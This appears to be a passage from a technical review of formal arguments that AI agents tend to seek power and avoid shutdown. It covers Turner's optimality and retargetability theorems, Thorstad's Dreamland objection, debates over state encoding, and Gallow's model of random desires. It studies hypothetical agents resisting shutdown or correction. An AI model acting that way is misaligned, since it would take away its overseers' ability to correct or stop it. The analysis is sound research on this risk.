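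A Dreamland of three states is large enough if the agent can also stay in each of them, since one can match an entrance and the other two can match the rooms beyond it. With IID uniform rewards and γ near 1, replacing the terminal state with three dream states raises the probability that the third exit is optimal from 24 to 49 per cent, leaving 32 per cent for right and 19 per cent for left. The third exit's probability approaches 100 per cent as Dreamland grows.

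Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Suppose first that Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Designers could then easily remedy the danger they describe by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. An agent that would not shut down would go there and count sheep instead. Thorstad argues that a threat must be durable, meaning that people can't easily fix it, to support a claim of existential risk, and that this threat would not be durable.

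They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But if this answer is right, the number of states behind an exit is a poor predictor of how often agents take it. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland without changing behaviour much, so representing shutdown as one state in a model gives little evidence about whether agents would avoid it.

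### Splitting one state out of eleven

The numbers are easiest to follow with eleven final states, one of which is shutdown. A very patient agent can choose any of them, and their rewards are IID with a continuous distribution. Shutdown has the highest reward with probability 1/11. Now split shutdown into k states, each with its own independent reward, and let the agent choose among them. There are 10 + k final states, all equally likely to be the best, so

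P(shutdown is optimal) = k/(10 + k).

The probability stays at 1/11 if every reward function must instead give the k states the same reward, as in the example where chocolate and the hug were always worth the same.

| Shutdown states (k) | Independent rewards | Same reward for all k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |

If an agent values the k states similarly but not identically, the probability that shutdown is optimal stays close to the figures in the last column. Suppose the states share a basic reward that is uniform on [0, 1], and each adds its own independent bonus, uniform between 0 and 0.05. The ten alternatives have uniform rewards as before. The probability is then about 1/11 + 0.05 · k/(k+1), which is 13.6 per cent for k = 10 and never exceeds 14.1 per cent, however many states there are.

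The formula k/(10 + k) also requires that the agent can choose its shutdown state. If shutdown always leads to the same one of the k states, the probability remains 1/11. If shutdown leads to one of the k states at random, the agent can expect only the average of their rewards. For k = 2 and uniform rewards, shutdown is then optimal for just 3 per cent of reward functions, compared with 17 per cent when the agent can choose. Dreamland is therefore a different environment, not just a new description of an ordinary off switch, because the agent keeps a choice that an off switch would take away.

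This weakens the first half of Thorstad's dilemma. An agent that wants to cure a disease gains nothing from choosing among dreams if all of them leave the disease uncured. Dreamland attracts only agents that care enough about their choice of dream to give up everything outside it. A designer who could reliably instil such preferences could instead make the agent prefer shutdown. So one can accept the result of the vote without accepting Dreamland as a practical remedy. But the argument for shutdown avoidance relied on the same kind of vote, and it has the same weakness if a designer chooses the agent's goal.

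The theorems remain true under the second half of the dilemma, but they are harder to apply. If all plausible goals assign the same value to every dream state, nothing an agent does in Dreamland affects its return, so Dreamland can count as one terminal state. The theorems apply to the smaller environment that results and give the original comparisons again. They do not give those comparisons in the larger environment, because an orbit there includes many goals that value the dream states differently from one another. With three dream states, the junction has ten states, and there are 120 ways to put a reward of 1 on three of them and 0 on the rest. Only 36 of these give all three dream states the same reward.

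An analyst therefore has to decide which states can differ in reward before counting them, and this decision affects the alternatives as much as shutdown. If each of the other ten final states also splits into k states with independent rewards, the probability of shutdown returns to 1/11. If plausible goals assign the same reward to nine of the ten alternatives, only three distinct outcomes remain, and the probability of shutdown rises to 1/3 if their rewards are independent.

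### Who decides what counts as a state?

Turner had addressed a related objection in May 2021. A forum user named ofer had argued that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about what to include in a state, unless the reward distribution is chosen carefully. Others made the same objection to claims about which actions tend to be optimal. If one branch leads to a single terminal state, an objector can say that this state is really a million states that look alike to us. Most optimal policies would then take that branch, because it would let the agent choose among a million terminal states.

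Turner wrote in *MDPs are not subjective* that he had once agreed with this but now thought it was wrong. A trained policy receives an input and produces an output, and its designers decide how to encode both. The input might be a Pac-Man screen or a set of camera images, and the output might be a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor or to the game. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now, then these encodings and the part of the world the agent interacts with determine the states, actions and transitions.

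An objector might propose that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is actually 5 googolplex different terminal states, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Turner replies that this is a false factual claim about the encoding. It would mean that designers could write reward functions that distinguish 5 googolplex versions of the same death. If they could, he adds, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. So he had already accepted the first half of Thorstad's dilemma for any agent whose encoding separates the states.

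In a comment on the forum version of the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Adam agreed that the world constrains the model once someone has chosen an interface, but thought this only moved the subjective choice to the interface. For example, a modeller could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost and meeting it would then each lead to one final state, so with IID rewards each would be optimal half the time.

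Adam expected practical needs to rule out the extreme descriptions. A model has to be detailed enough for good play, which excludes the three-state version, and simple enough to use, which excludes models full of irrelevant detail. He thought the reasonable models in between would mostly lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking, even if no single one was correct.

Turner replied that his claim didn't require a unique encoding. To predict how agents will behave, he would:

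1. Start from the underlying environment.
2. Consider the encodings that designers might give the agent.
3. For each encoding, choose a distribution over the goals that they might assign.
4. Apply the theorems.

He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would. Adam also worried that someone might have to run a dangerous agent to find out which model was correct. Turner answered that this was unnecessary, since anyone who knows the encodings and the dynamics can work out the model in advance.

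In the example with eleven final states, let q be the observer's probability that the agent's encoding separates k = 10 shutdown states and that its goals value them independently. Otherwise, the agent treats them as one. The probability that shutdown is optimal is then

q · 10/20 + (1−q) · 1/11.

For q = 0.1 this is about 13 per cent. Even if k were very large instead of 10, it would be only about 18 per cent. An observer can therefore make a definite prediction without knowing the encoding, but the prediction depends on which encodings and goals the observer judges likely.

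### How far the reply goes

Turner's reply works well against someone who invents states that a particular agent can't distinguish. It is less helpful when nobody has built the agent yet, because there is no encoding to inspect. Turner and colleagues also intend their results to apply to such cases, where an observer has to guess the encoding as well as the goal.

Turner's condition was that the next input must depend only on the current input and action. This can rule out a model that omits detail, but it permits extra detail. The three-state Pac-Man fails the condition if another ghost can kill the agent later, because the danger depends on positions that the model leaves out. If every screen also displays a list of past moves, the condition still holds, because the next screen depends only on the current screen and the next move.

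The condition also doesn't determine the number of final states. Every final screen leads only to itself, so a model that merges them all into one satisfies the condition too. Such a model would be useless for comparing endings, but only because goals may value those endings differently. The dynamics determine which endings an agent can choose between, but not whether it has a reason to choose one over another.

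Even a known encoding gives only an upper limit on how many states a goal can distinguish. For example, a Pac-Man agent may see every ghost's position on the final screen while its reward depends only on the score. Turner stated that the encodings determine which reward functions designers can express, and that the theory should reflect this. It does, but an IID distribution also assumes that the agent's goal gives a separate reward to every state the agent can distinguish, which the agent's architecture does not establish.

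### A blog that nobody reads

ofer's original objection used the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, and the map becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With IID rewards, neighbouring branches are equally good on average, so no state the student can choose offers more POWER than another, and no action is more likely to be optimal than any other.

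A sales chatbot is a less artificial example. Its state could be everything it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the browser window, and the state includes them, its map is again a regular tree. Turner agreed and saw no problem with the result. Nothing that happens in this model changes the chatbot's ability to produce text, so there is no reason for most reward functions to favour some strings over others.

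ofer replied that a capable enough chatbot could manipulate the customer, take control of computers and stop people from interfering, all to increase the customer's payments. In a later version of the example, the state records the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and the chatbot's text simply appears there. Turner answered that one reward function can favour taking over the world, but instrumental convergence requires most reward functions to do so. Most don't favour it if every string leaves the atoms in a different arrangement and each arrangement has its own independent reward.

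The two were asking about different distributions. Turner's answer concerned all reward functions over the states, while ofer was interested in the goals people might actually give an AI system, such as earning money. Later, ofer described a device that records every action and changes nothing else. Adding it to any environment produces a regular tree, and it seemed absurd that merely recording actions could remove the reasons for seeking power.

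Turner replied that adding the record does not remove the advantage for the original goals, because every optimality probability stays the same if the goals ignore the record. The advantage disappears only if the new goals can assign different values to two worlds that differ only in their records. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it makes the result depend on whether goals are allowed to take the record into account.

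Shutdown also limits the objection because a student who has died cannot write a blog, so that branch of the tree stops dividing. ofer agreed that the argument does not apply to environments where the agent can lose its influence. Shutdown could be as varied as survival only if the record kept listing the agent's choices after they stopped having any effect.

### A separate reward for every history

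A record of past actions lets the reward depend on an agent's whole history instead of its current state. Turner examined goals that depend on history later in 2021. In a small version of his example, an agent sees an image with two dark pixels and makes three moves, each of which normally flips one pixel. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it shuts down, and its later moves don't change the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, its later moves work normally.

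The table shows how many outcomes a goal can distinguish after each first move, and how often flipping pixel 1 is optimal if the values of those outcomes are drawn IID from a continuous distribution.

| What a goal can distinguish | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after survival | Shutdown optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| every sequence of moves and images | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| every sequence of images | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
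| the last image, and whether the agent survived | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| only whether the agent survived | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the two moves after shutdown can still be made in four ways. The moves have no effect, but the four sequences can have different values under a goal. Each history that begins with pixel 1 has a counterpart that begins with pixel 2 and has the same later moves. Swapping the values within every such pair turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equal numbers of both.

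This argument works for any two actions in a deterministic environment where the agent always has the same number of moves available. Turner compared typical optimal behaviour under such goals to random twitching. Rohin Shah had made the related point that these goals rule out little. Any behaviour, even constant twitching, is optimal under a goal that assigns a value of 1 to histories that follow it and 0 to the rest.

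Survival has the advantage again in the second row because the goal depends only on the images, not the moves. After shutdown, all four sequences of moves produce the same images, so they count as one outcome. After survival, they produce four different sequences of images, which makes five outcomes in total. For any list of five values, shutdown is strictly best in at most one fifth of the ways to assign them to these outcomes. With fifty moves, there are 2^49 sequences after survival, and shutdown is optimal for about one goal in 560 trillion.

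The third row corresponds most closely to rewards in an MDP. If the agent stays at the last image forever and maximises its average reward, only that image matters. Many different histories end in the same image, so survival offers fewer outcomes than in the second row. Even with fifty moves, an agent that survives can end at only two images, so shutdown remains optimal for one third of goals. Turner therefore described instrumental convergence as strong for goals about sequences of observations, moderate for goals about states, and absent for goals about sequences of actions and observations.

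The probability that shutdown is optimal therefore does not always fall as goals become more detailed. From the bottom of the table upward, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/5, but returns to 1/2 once goals also distinguish moves that have no effect.

### Goals built from features

Turner also explored how the count changes when rewards depend only on a few features of a state. In one example, a small grid has two places to settle on the left and three on the right. If each place has its own IID reward, going right is optimal for three fifths of reward functions when γ is near 1. In a second version, the reward depends only on the shape drawn on the agent's square. The left has only a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star, so going right is optimal for two thirds of the ways to rank the three shapes.

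Features can also remove the advantage. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive, as in the last row of the table, neither outcome has more members. In another of Turner's grids, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. The agent can reach the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) on the left, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the right. If both weights are negative, going left is best, and it is still best when the weights are exchanged, so the exchange argument behind the theorems fails for these weights.

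ofer proposed a simplicity prior, which might restore the advantage without anyone having to choose the features. Such a prior would give little weight to goals that demand a long, arbitrary sequence of actions, because describing n independent choices between two actions takes about n bits. Turner was not convinced that this would be enough, since many goals about past actions also have short descriptions. For example, a rule that rewards an agent for always pressing the same button takes only a few words to state, and it gives the agent no reason to stay alive if the record of actions continues after shutdown.

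## Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge: agents that do not optimise

Optimality probability describes an agent that always finds a best policy for its goal. Most real agents don't, because they search for a limited time, make random errors or stop at the first plan that is good enough. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore generalise from optimal agents to procedures with adjustable parameters θ, which can be a reward function or any other input that changes the selection. They write p(X | θ) for the probability that a procedure selects an outcome from the set X, and ask how many settings of θ make it more likely to select from one set than from another.

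### An apple, a cherry and a ghost

The first example reduces Pac-Man to three final states. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and ends up with either an apple or a cherry. The smaller set, A, contains only the ghost, and the larger set, B, contains the two fruits.

Suppose first that the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, where utility is the number that the agent's goal assigns to a final state. Two of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes give the ghost the 10. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's in those two produces the other four. The table lists utilities in the order ghost, apple, cherry.

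| Ghost is best | After swapping ghost and apple | After swapping ghost and cherry |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Each arrangement appears exactly once, so a fruit is best in twice as many arrangements as the ghost.

Orbits with repeated values have at least the same ratio. With the utilities 10, 0 and 0, the ghost is best in one arrangement and a fruit is best in two. With 10, 10 and 0, the ghost ties with a fruit in two arrangements and is worse than both fruits in the third. If all three utilities are equal, the only arrangement is a tie.

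### Redirecting a procedure

A setting θ favours A if p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ), and favours B if the reverse is true. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. A permutation never turns two different settings into the same one, so at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

At the junction, Turner and colleagues used the agent's optimality to prove that exchanging rewards reversed its choice. Here the property is defined as that reversal, so the counting step works for any procedure that has it. The remaining task is to show that a given procedure has the property.

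The main theorem uses several permutations at once:

Suppose that for each orbit there are n permutations, each of which turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B. Suppose also that no two of these permutations produce the same setting, even when they start from different settings. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A.

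If m members of an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations produces a group of m members that favour B. These groups do not overlap, so they contain nm members in total. In the fruit example, n is 2, and the two groups are the second and third columns of the table.

The condition on overlap is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which a procedure prefers the ghost when the three parameter values are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and prefers the fruits in the other three arrangements. Swapping the first two values, or the first and last, always redirects it from the ghost to the fruits. But both swaps produce the same three arrangements. For example, swapping the first two values of (2, 1, 3) gives (1, 2, 3), and so does swapping the first and last values of (3, 2, 1). The orbit therefore splits three to three.

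The comparisons still do not add up to a ranking, and even two-to-one majorities can form a cycle. Suppose a procedure has three settings in one orbit and selects outcomes x, y and z with these probabilities:

| Setting | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three settings favour x over y, two favour y over z, and two favour z over x.

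### Why disjoint copies are enough

The theorem's conditions are easier to check for procedures that depend only on each option's expected utility. An option is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. A set of options B contains n copies of a set A if there are n involutions φ₁, …, φₙ, each of which maps A to a subset of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the involutions also leave the full set of options unchanged, the n-to-1 ratio holds for these procedures in every orbit of utility functions.

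Write Bᵢ for the copy of A that φᵢ produces, and φᵢu for the utility function u after the same relabelling.

1. The procedure ignores labels, so relabelling the options and the utilities together changes nothing. Hence p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) and p(A | φᵢu) = p(Bᵢ | u).
2. Suppose u favours A. Since Bᵢ is part of B, p(B | φᵢu) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢu). So φᵢu favours B.
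3. Suppose two involutions produced the same utility function v, with φᵢu = φⱼw = v, where u and w both favour A. Because φᵢ leaves Bⱼ in place, p(A | w) = p(Bⱼ | v) = p(Bⱼ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u). Exchanging the roles of u and w gives p(A | u) < p(A | w), which is a contradiction. So the results never overlap.

The proof does not require the procedure to prefer higher utility. But the copies must still match exactly, so a Pac-Man ghost that moves at random can prevent this theorem from applying, as it did with the corollary about avoiding a single death.

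The theorem also handles only whole numbers of copies. If A contains two certain outcomes and B contains three others, B contains only one full copy of A, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of only 1 to 1. With five different utilities, the true ratio for an optimiser is 3 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a general result for fractional ratios but do not prove it.

### Satisficers, noisy choosers and minimisers

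The theorem covers a wide range of procedures besides maximisation:

- A Boltzmann chooser selects each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its expected utility and T is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice more random.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
- A quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction of the options, ranked by expected utility.
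- A best-of-k chooser draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest expected utility.

The next table applies these to the ghost and the fruits with utilities 10, 5 and 0. It gives the probability of selecting the ghost for each utility the ghost can have, followed by a count of the six arrangements. The ghost has each utility in two of them.

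| Procedure | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 | Favour fruit | Favour ghost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| best of 2 draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| quantiliser, top half | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
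| satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| uniformly random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| always the ghost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli state that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour the fruits for the maximiser, minimiser, Boltzmann chooser and satisficer. But in their figures for the satisficer, only two of the six arrangements strictly favour the fruits, and the other four are tied. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours the ghost.

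The procedure in the last row is not retargetable because its choice does not depend on its parameters, so permuting them has no effect. An agent that replays a fixed recording of someone else's moves would be similar, since changing its utility function would not change its moves. The uniformly random procedure does not depend on its parameters either, but it meets the definition trivially because no setting favours the ghost.

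The minimiser and the random chooser make it harder to interpret these results as claims about what agents want. The random chooser has no goal, but it ends up with a fruit two times out of three because there are two fruits and one ghost, and because the model lets it bring about any outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli call choosing the larger set power-seeking because an agent has to stay alive to reach that set, so a procedure can tend to seek power in this sense without valuing anything.

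The parameters need not describe a goal either. In another example, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1. The number's orbit consists of all six numbers, five of which lead to a fruit. If the procedure instead picked the ghost for every number except 6, five numbers would lead to the ghost, even though the game and its three outcomes would be the same.

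### Optimality probability as a special case

To recover optimality probability, let p(X | R) be 1 if some option in X is optimal for the reward function R, and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over reward functions drawn from a distribution D gives the probability that X contains an optimal option. D can then serve as the parameter θ, and its orbit is the orbit of distributions from the junction example. The earlier vote counts are the case n = 1.

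Turner and colleagues had left open whether more copies guarantee a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do for average-optimal policies. If one set of long-run outcomes contains n copies of another, and the earlier condition on shared states holds, then the reward functions favouring the larger set outnumber those favouring the smaller by at least n to 1 in every orbit. At the junction, the agent can stay forever in the terminal state or in any of three rooms. Avoiding the terminal state therefore gives at least as high an average reward as entering it for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit.

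The guarantee can be checked on the orbit of reward functions that give 1 in one of the eight states and 0 elsewhere. If the reward is in the terminal state, entering that state is the only average-optimal choice. If it is in one of the four rooms, going elsewhere is better. The other three reward functions in the orbit produce ties. The ratio is therefore 4 to 1, slightly above the guaranteed 3 to 1. The baseline with independent uniform rewards is also consistent with the guarantee, since the terminal state was optimal for 113/480 of reward functions, just under a quarter.

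In Pac-Man, if the agent can reach 1,000 other final screens with certainty, the guaranteed ratio against immediate death rises from 1:1 to at least 1,000:1. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal, but they do not calculate the figure for the actual game.

They also conjecture that a procedure which approaches optimal choice over time will show the same tendency after a long but finite run. An example is value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeatedly improving its estimates of each state's value.

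### Montezuma's Revenge: the first move and the last screen

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. It is hard for learning algorithms because points are rare. The player starts in a room with a locked exit and one key. Turner and Tadepalli analyse whether various procedures would leave this room. They report no experiments of their own and rely on proofs, informal arguments and one inference from published scores.

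A simpler version of the problem involves only the first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A simple learner tries moves 100 times, usually repeating the move with the highest estimated reward but exploring another with probability ε. Afterwards it keeps the move that looks best. This learner provably learns some move other than down for at least four times as many settings as it learns down.

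The proof assumes that the learner is almost certain to find the best move. The chance that it never tries this move is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 8 per cent for ε = 0.1 but 78 per cent for ε = 0.01, so the bound does not support the proof when there is very little exploration. If the learner starts with equal estimates for all moves and breaks ties evenly, symmetry alone gives the 4-to-1 ratio at any level of exploration.

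This result can imply the opposite of the results about survival. Suppose that every first move except down leads to death. A procedure that values the moves themselves will pick a fatal one under most settings, because four of the moves are fatal, whereas an optimiser that values final outcomes will usually press down, because survival leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure less worrying, but also less useful, if it can be redirected only among actions rather than among final outcomes.

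They therefore consider the screen after 1,000 steps. A reward function may now assign any number to any screen, and the procedure produces the screen with the highest reward, choosing at random among ties. Some screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. Let n be the number of these divided by the number of other reachable screens, rounded down. The procedure then leaves the room by a ratio of at least n to 1 in every orbit. The proof still holds if the agent leaves and comes back, since this only adds to the cases of leaving.

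The ratio is proved, but n is not measured, because Turner and Tadepalli do not count the screens. They argue that leaving gives access to many more combinations of rooms, scores and items, which is plausible. A procedure that picks one of the reachable screens at random would usually leave the room as well. Picking a screen at random is different from pressing buttons at random, much as driving to a random address is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

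### Rewards for items and the role of exploration

Few designers would assign a separate reward to every screen. In a more realistic version, the reward is a weighted sum of the items in the agent's inventory at the end, with one weight for each of the four kinds. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with one key or with nothing. Turner and Tadepalli assume that an agent which leaves has time to finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. When the weights are positive, swapping the key's weight with that of each other item turns any weighting that favours staying into three that favour leaving. Across all rearrangements of the weights, an agent that always obtains the best inventory therefore favours leaving over staying by at least 3 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli state this result for all weights, but their proof covers only positive ones.

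That agent already knows how to reach every inventory, whereas a learning algorithm has to learn how. Here, retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The analysis covers three levels of exploration.

DQN, a 2015 method that learns to estimate the value of each move from the screen, scored zero in published tests on this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. If so, it would never receive a reward for an item, so it would train the same way and stay in the first room whatever weights were given to the item rewards. This conclusion applies only to rewards for items. A reward for standing closer to the key might produce different behaviour from the same algorithm, so whether a method is retargetable depends on which parameters someone is allowed to change.

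The second learner, which is hypothetical, can explore three more rooms and bring back a sword, with or without the key. Turner and Tadepalli assume the weights are positive and all different. They argue that if the learner stays in the first room, the key must have a larger weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make the learner fetch the sword.

The conclusion is right, but the exchange is unnecessary. If both weights are positive, a key and a sword together are always worth more than a key alone, so a learner that finds the best inventory within its reach always leaves the room. The exchange matters if weights can be negative. With +2 for a key and −1 for a sword, it is best to finish with only the key, which the agent can do without leaving. Exchanging the weights makes it best to finish with only the sword. If both weights are negative, the agent should finish with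 nothing, and exchanging them doesn't change that.

The third learner is Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli say it is "probably good at exploring" with these rewards and would therefore be even more retargetable. They do not test this by training it on different weights.

From these cases, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. If only the starting screen is rewarded, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If the reward is moved to the final screen, a weak algorithm fails to reach it, while a strong one learns to finish the game. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn to resist shutdown only once its training could find the long sequence of actions required. They label the extension to real-world agents as speculation, partly because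 it assumes that different rewards would give agents different goals.

### Counting settings and choosing them

Turner (2022) draws a stronger conclusion in the abstract of the thesis that includes these results. He writes that because most goals conflict with human ones, "the agent would very probably resist correction". This treats a proportion of possible goals as the probability that an agent someone has built would resist correction. The theorem supports the proportion, within the environments it covers, but the probability also depends on how people and training processes arrive at the agent's setting.

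A useful general-purpose system has to respond to its instructions. That responsiveness supports the count, and it also lets a designer aim the system at a rare outcome if the designer can identify the right setting.

An uneven distribution over settings weakens the ratio. Suppose designers are at most c times as likely to choose any given setting that favours A as any one of the n settings that its permutations produce. The settings that favour B are then together at least n/c times as likely as those that favour A. If n is 1,000 and c is 10, B still has an advantage of at least 100 to 1. If c is 1,000 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage.

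Under a simplicity prior, which penalises every extra bit of description, c can easily grow with n. Specifying one of n permutations generally takes about log₂ n bits, which divides a typical partner's probability by about n. Together, the n partners contribute about as much to the bound as a single partner with a short description. Having a million copies does not by itself make B a million times as likely, although the true probability may be higher than the bound.

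An analyst applying the theorem can use knowledge about designers only to decide which settings to allow. If designers would never reward the ghost more than a fruit, the analyst can exclude every setting that does so. But the allowed settings in an orbit still count equally, however likely designers are to choose them.

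## An agent with random desires about whole worlds: Gallow's three biases

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what random goals imply in ordinary decision theory, where an agent compares acts by how good their results are likely to be, rather than collecting rewards state by state. His target is Bostrom's argument that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. That argument combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires are in effect a random draw from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully. He calls such an agent Sia and asks which acts it would be likely to choose.

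Gallow asks what Sia would choose rather than what would be useful to it, because pursuing something useful has drawbacks and risks. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire.

### The model and the 1/n standard

A world, in this model, is a complete way for things to turn out, including all of history. Sia's desires are a function D that gives each world a number. If P(W | A) is the probability that world W results from act A, the expected utility of A is

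EU(A) = Σ P(W | A) · D(W),

where the sum runs over all worlds. Sia chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Gallow assumes that there are finitely many worlds and makes three main assumptions about an onlooker's beliefs about D:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- Each D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
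- The values of different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about the others.

He also assumes that each D(W) has a continuous distribution. Some results need the stronger assumption that every D(W) has the same normal distribution.

An act counts as convergent if the probability that Sia chooses it from n available acts is greater than 1/n, so a convergent act can still be unlikely. With a hundred acts, for example, one that Sia has a 2 per cent chance of choosing is convergent.

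Gallow also considers "grand world" decisions, in which each world includes the act Sia chose, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. In such a decision, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike interrupting its work to seize resources, whatever it gains from them. These desires resemble the rewards over whole histories under which shutdown and survival were equally likely to be optimal.

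In the alternative, a "small world" decision, there can be acts that no desires would make better than all the others. Suppose there are three worlds, three acts that each bring about a different world for certain, and a fourth act that gives each world a probability of 1/3. If Sia values the worlds at 9, 2 and 4, the fourth act is worth 5. An average never exceeds the highest number in it, so the fourth act can't be better than all the others, whatever Sia desires. If the description of a world includes which act Sia chose, Sia may value not knowing what will happen, and the fourth act can be the best.

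### Why two acts come out even

For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. A desire favours the first act if it gives one value to a set of worlds which that act makes more likely than the second does, and a lower value to all other worlds. Swapping the two values produces a desire that favours the second act. In a grand world decision, every act is better than all its alternatives under some desires.

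This shows only that no act is ruled out. The thesis Gallow is testing is about probabilities, which a decision with three worlds can illustrate. One act, the sure act, leads to world 1 for certain. The other is a gamble that leads to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability. Let μ be 5.

If Sia's values for the three worlds are 9, 2 and 6, the sure act is worth 9 and the gamble 4. Reflecting each value about 5 changes them to 1, 8 and 4, which makes the sure act worth 1 and the gamble 6. Reflection always reverses the comparison, and under Gallow's assumptions the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals. Each act therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being the better one.

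Gallow proves this for any two acts with different expected consequences, however many worlds each could lead to. The proof depends on the symmetry assumption. Under the skewed distribution from the glade example, where high values are common and low ones rare, the sure act would beat the gamble with probability 19/36, or about 53 per cent.

### The bias towards leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, one act can be more likely than the others to be best even when every pair has even odds. The values of the sure act and the gamble have the same mean, μ, but the gamble's value is the average of two independent numbers, so it tends to be closer to μ. The sure act is more likely to be very good and also more likely to be very bad. A very bad act does Sia no harm if Sia chooses another, so the wider spread helps when an act has to beat several rivals at once.

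If desires are normal, the spread of an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This number is 1 for an act with a certain result and falls as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. Gallow proves that an act's chance of being chosen rises with it, provided the other acts stay the same. He illustrates the effect with three acts whose probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Acts that spread their probability evenly over one, two and four worlds produce these figures:

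| Worlds the act could lead to | Relative spread of its value | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 29% |

The randomly moving ghost in Pac-Man made certain death optimal more often for the same reason.

Even with this bias, no act has more than a 50 per cent chance of being chosen in a one-off choice, because an act must beat every rival to be the best, and it has only a 50 per cent chance of beating any particular one. A sure act's chance of being chosen approaches 50 per cent if all its rivals spread their probability over very many worlds. Gallow also proves that in grand world decisions with n acts, each act's chance is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

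The choice of standard matters because of this ceiling. If convergence meant that Sia was more likely than not to choose an act, no act in any one-off decision could qualify. Gallow sometimes says his biases give certain choices "better than even odds", but this matches the 1/n standard only when there are two acts. The reply to Gallow in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses binary choices and the "more likely than not" reading, and does not assume independence.

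### Planning ahead

When one choice leads to another, the result can depend on how Sia plans. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will want to do later and treats that as fixed. A resolute planner picks the best complete plan at the start and follows it, even if a later step no longer looks best. An agent that can bind its future self behaves like a resolute one.

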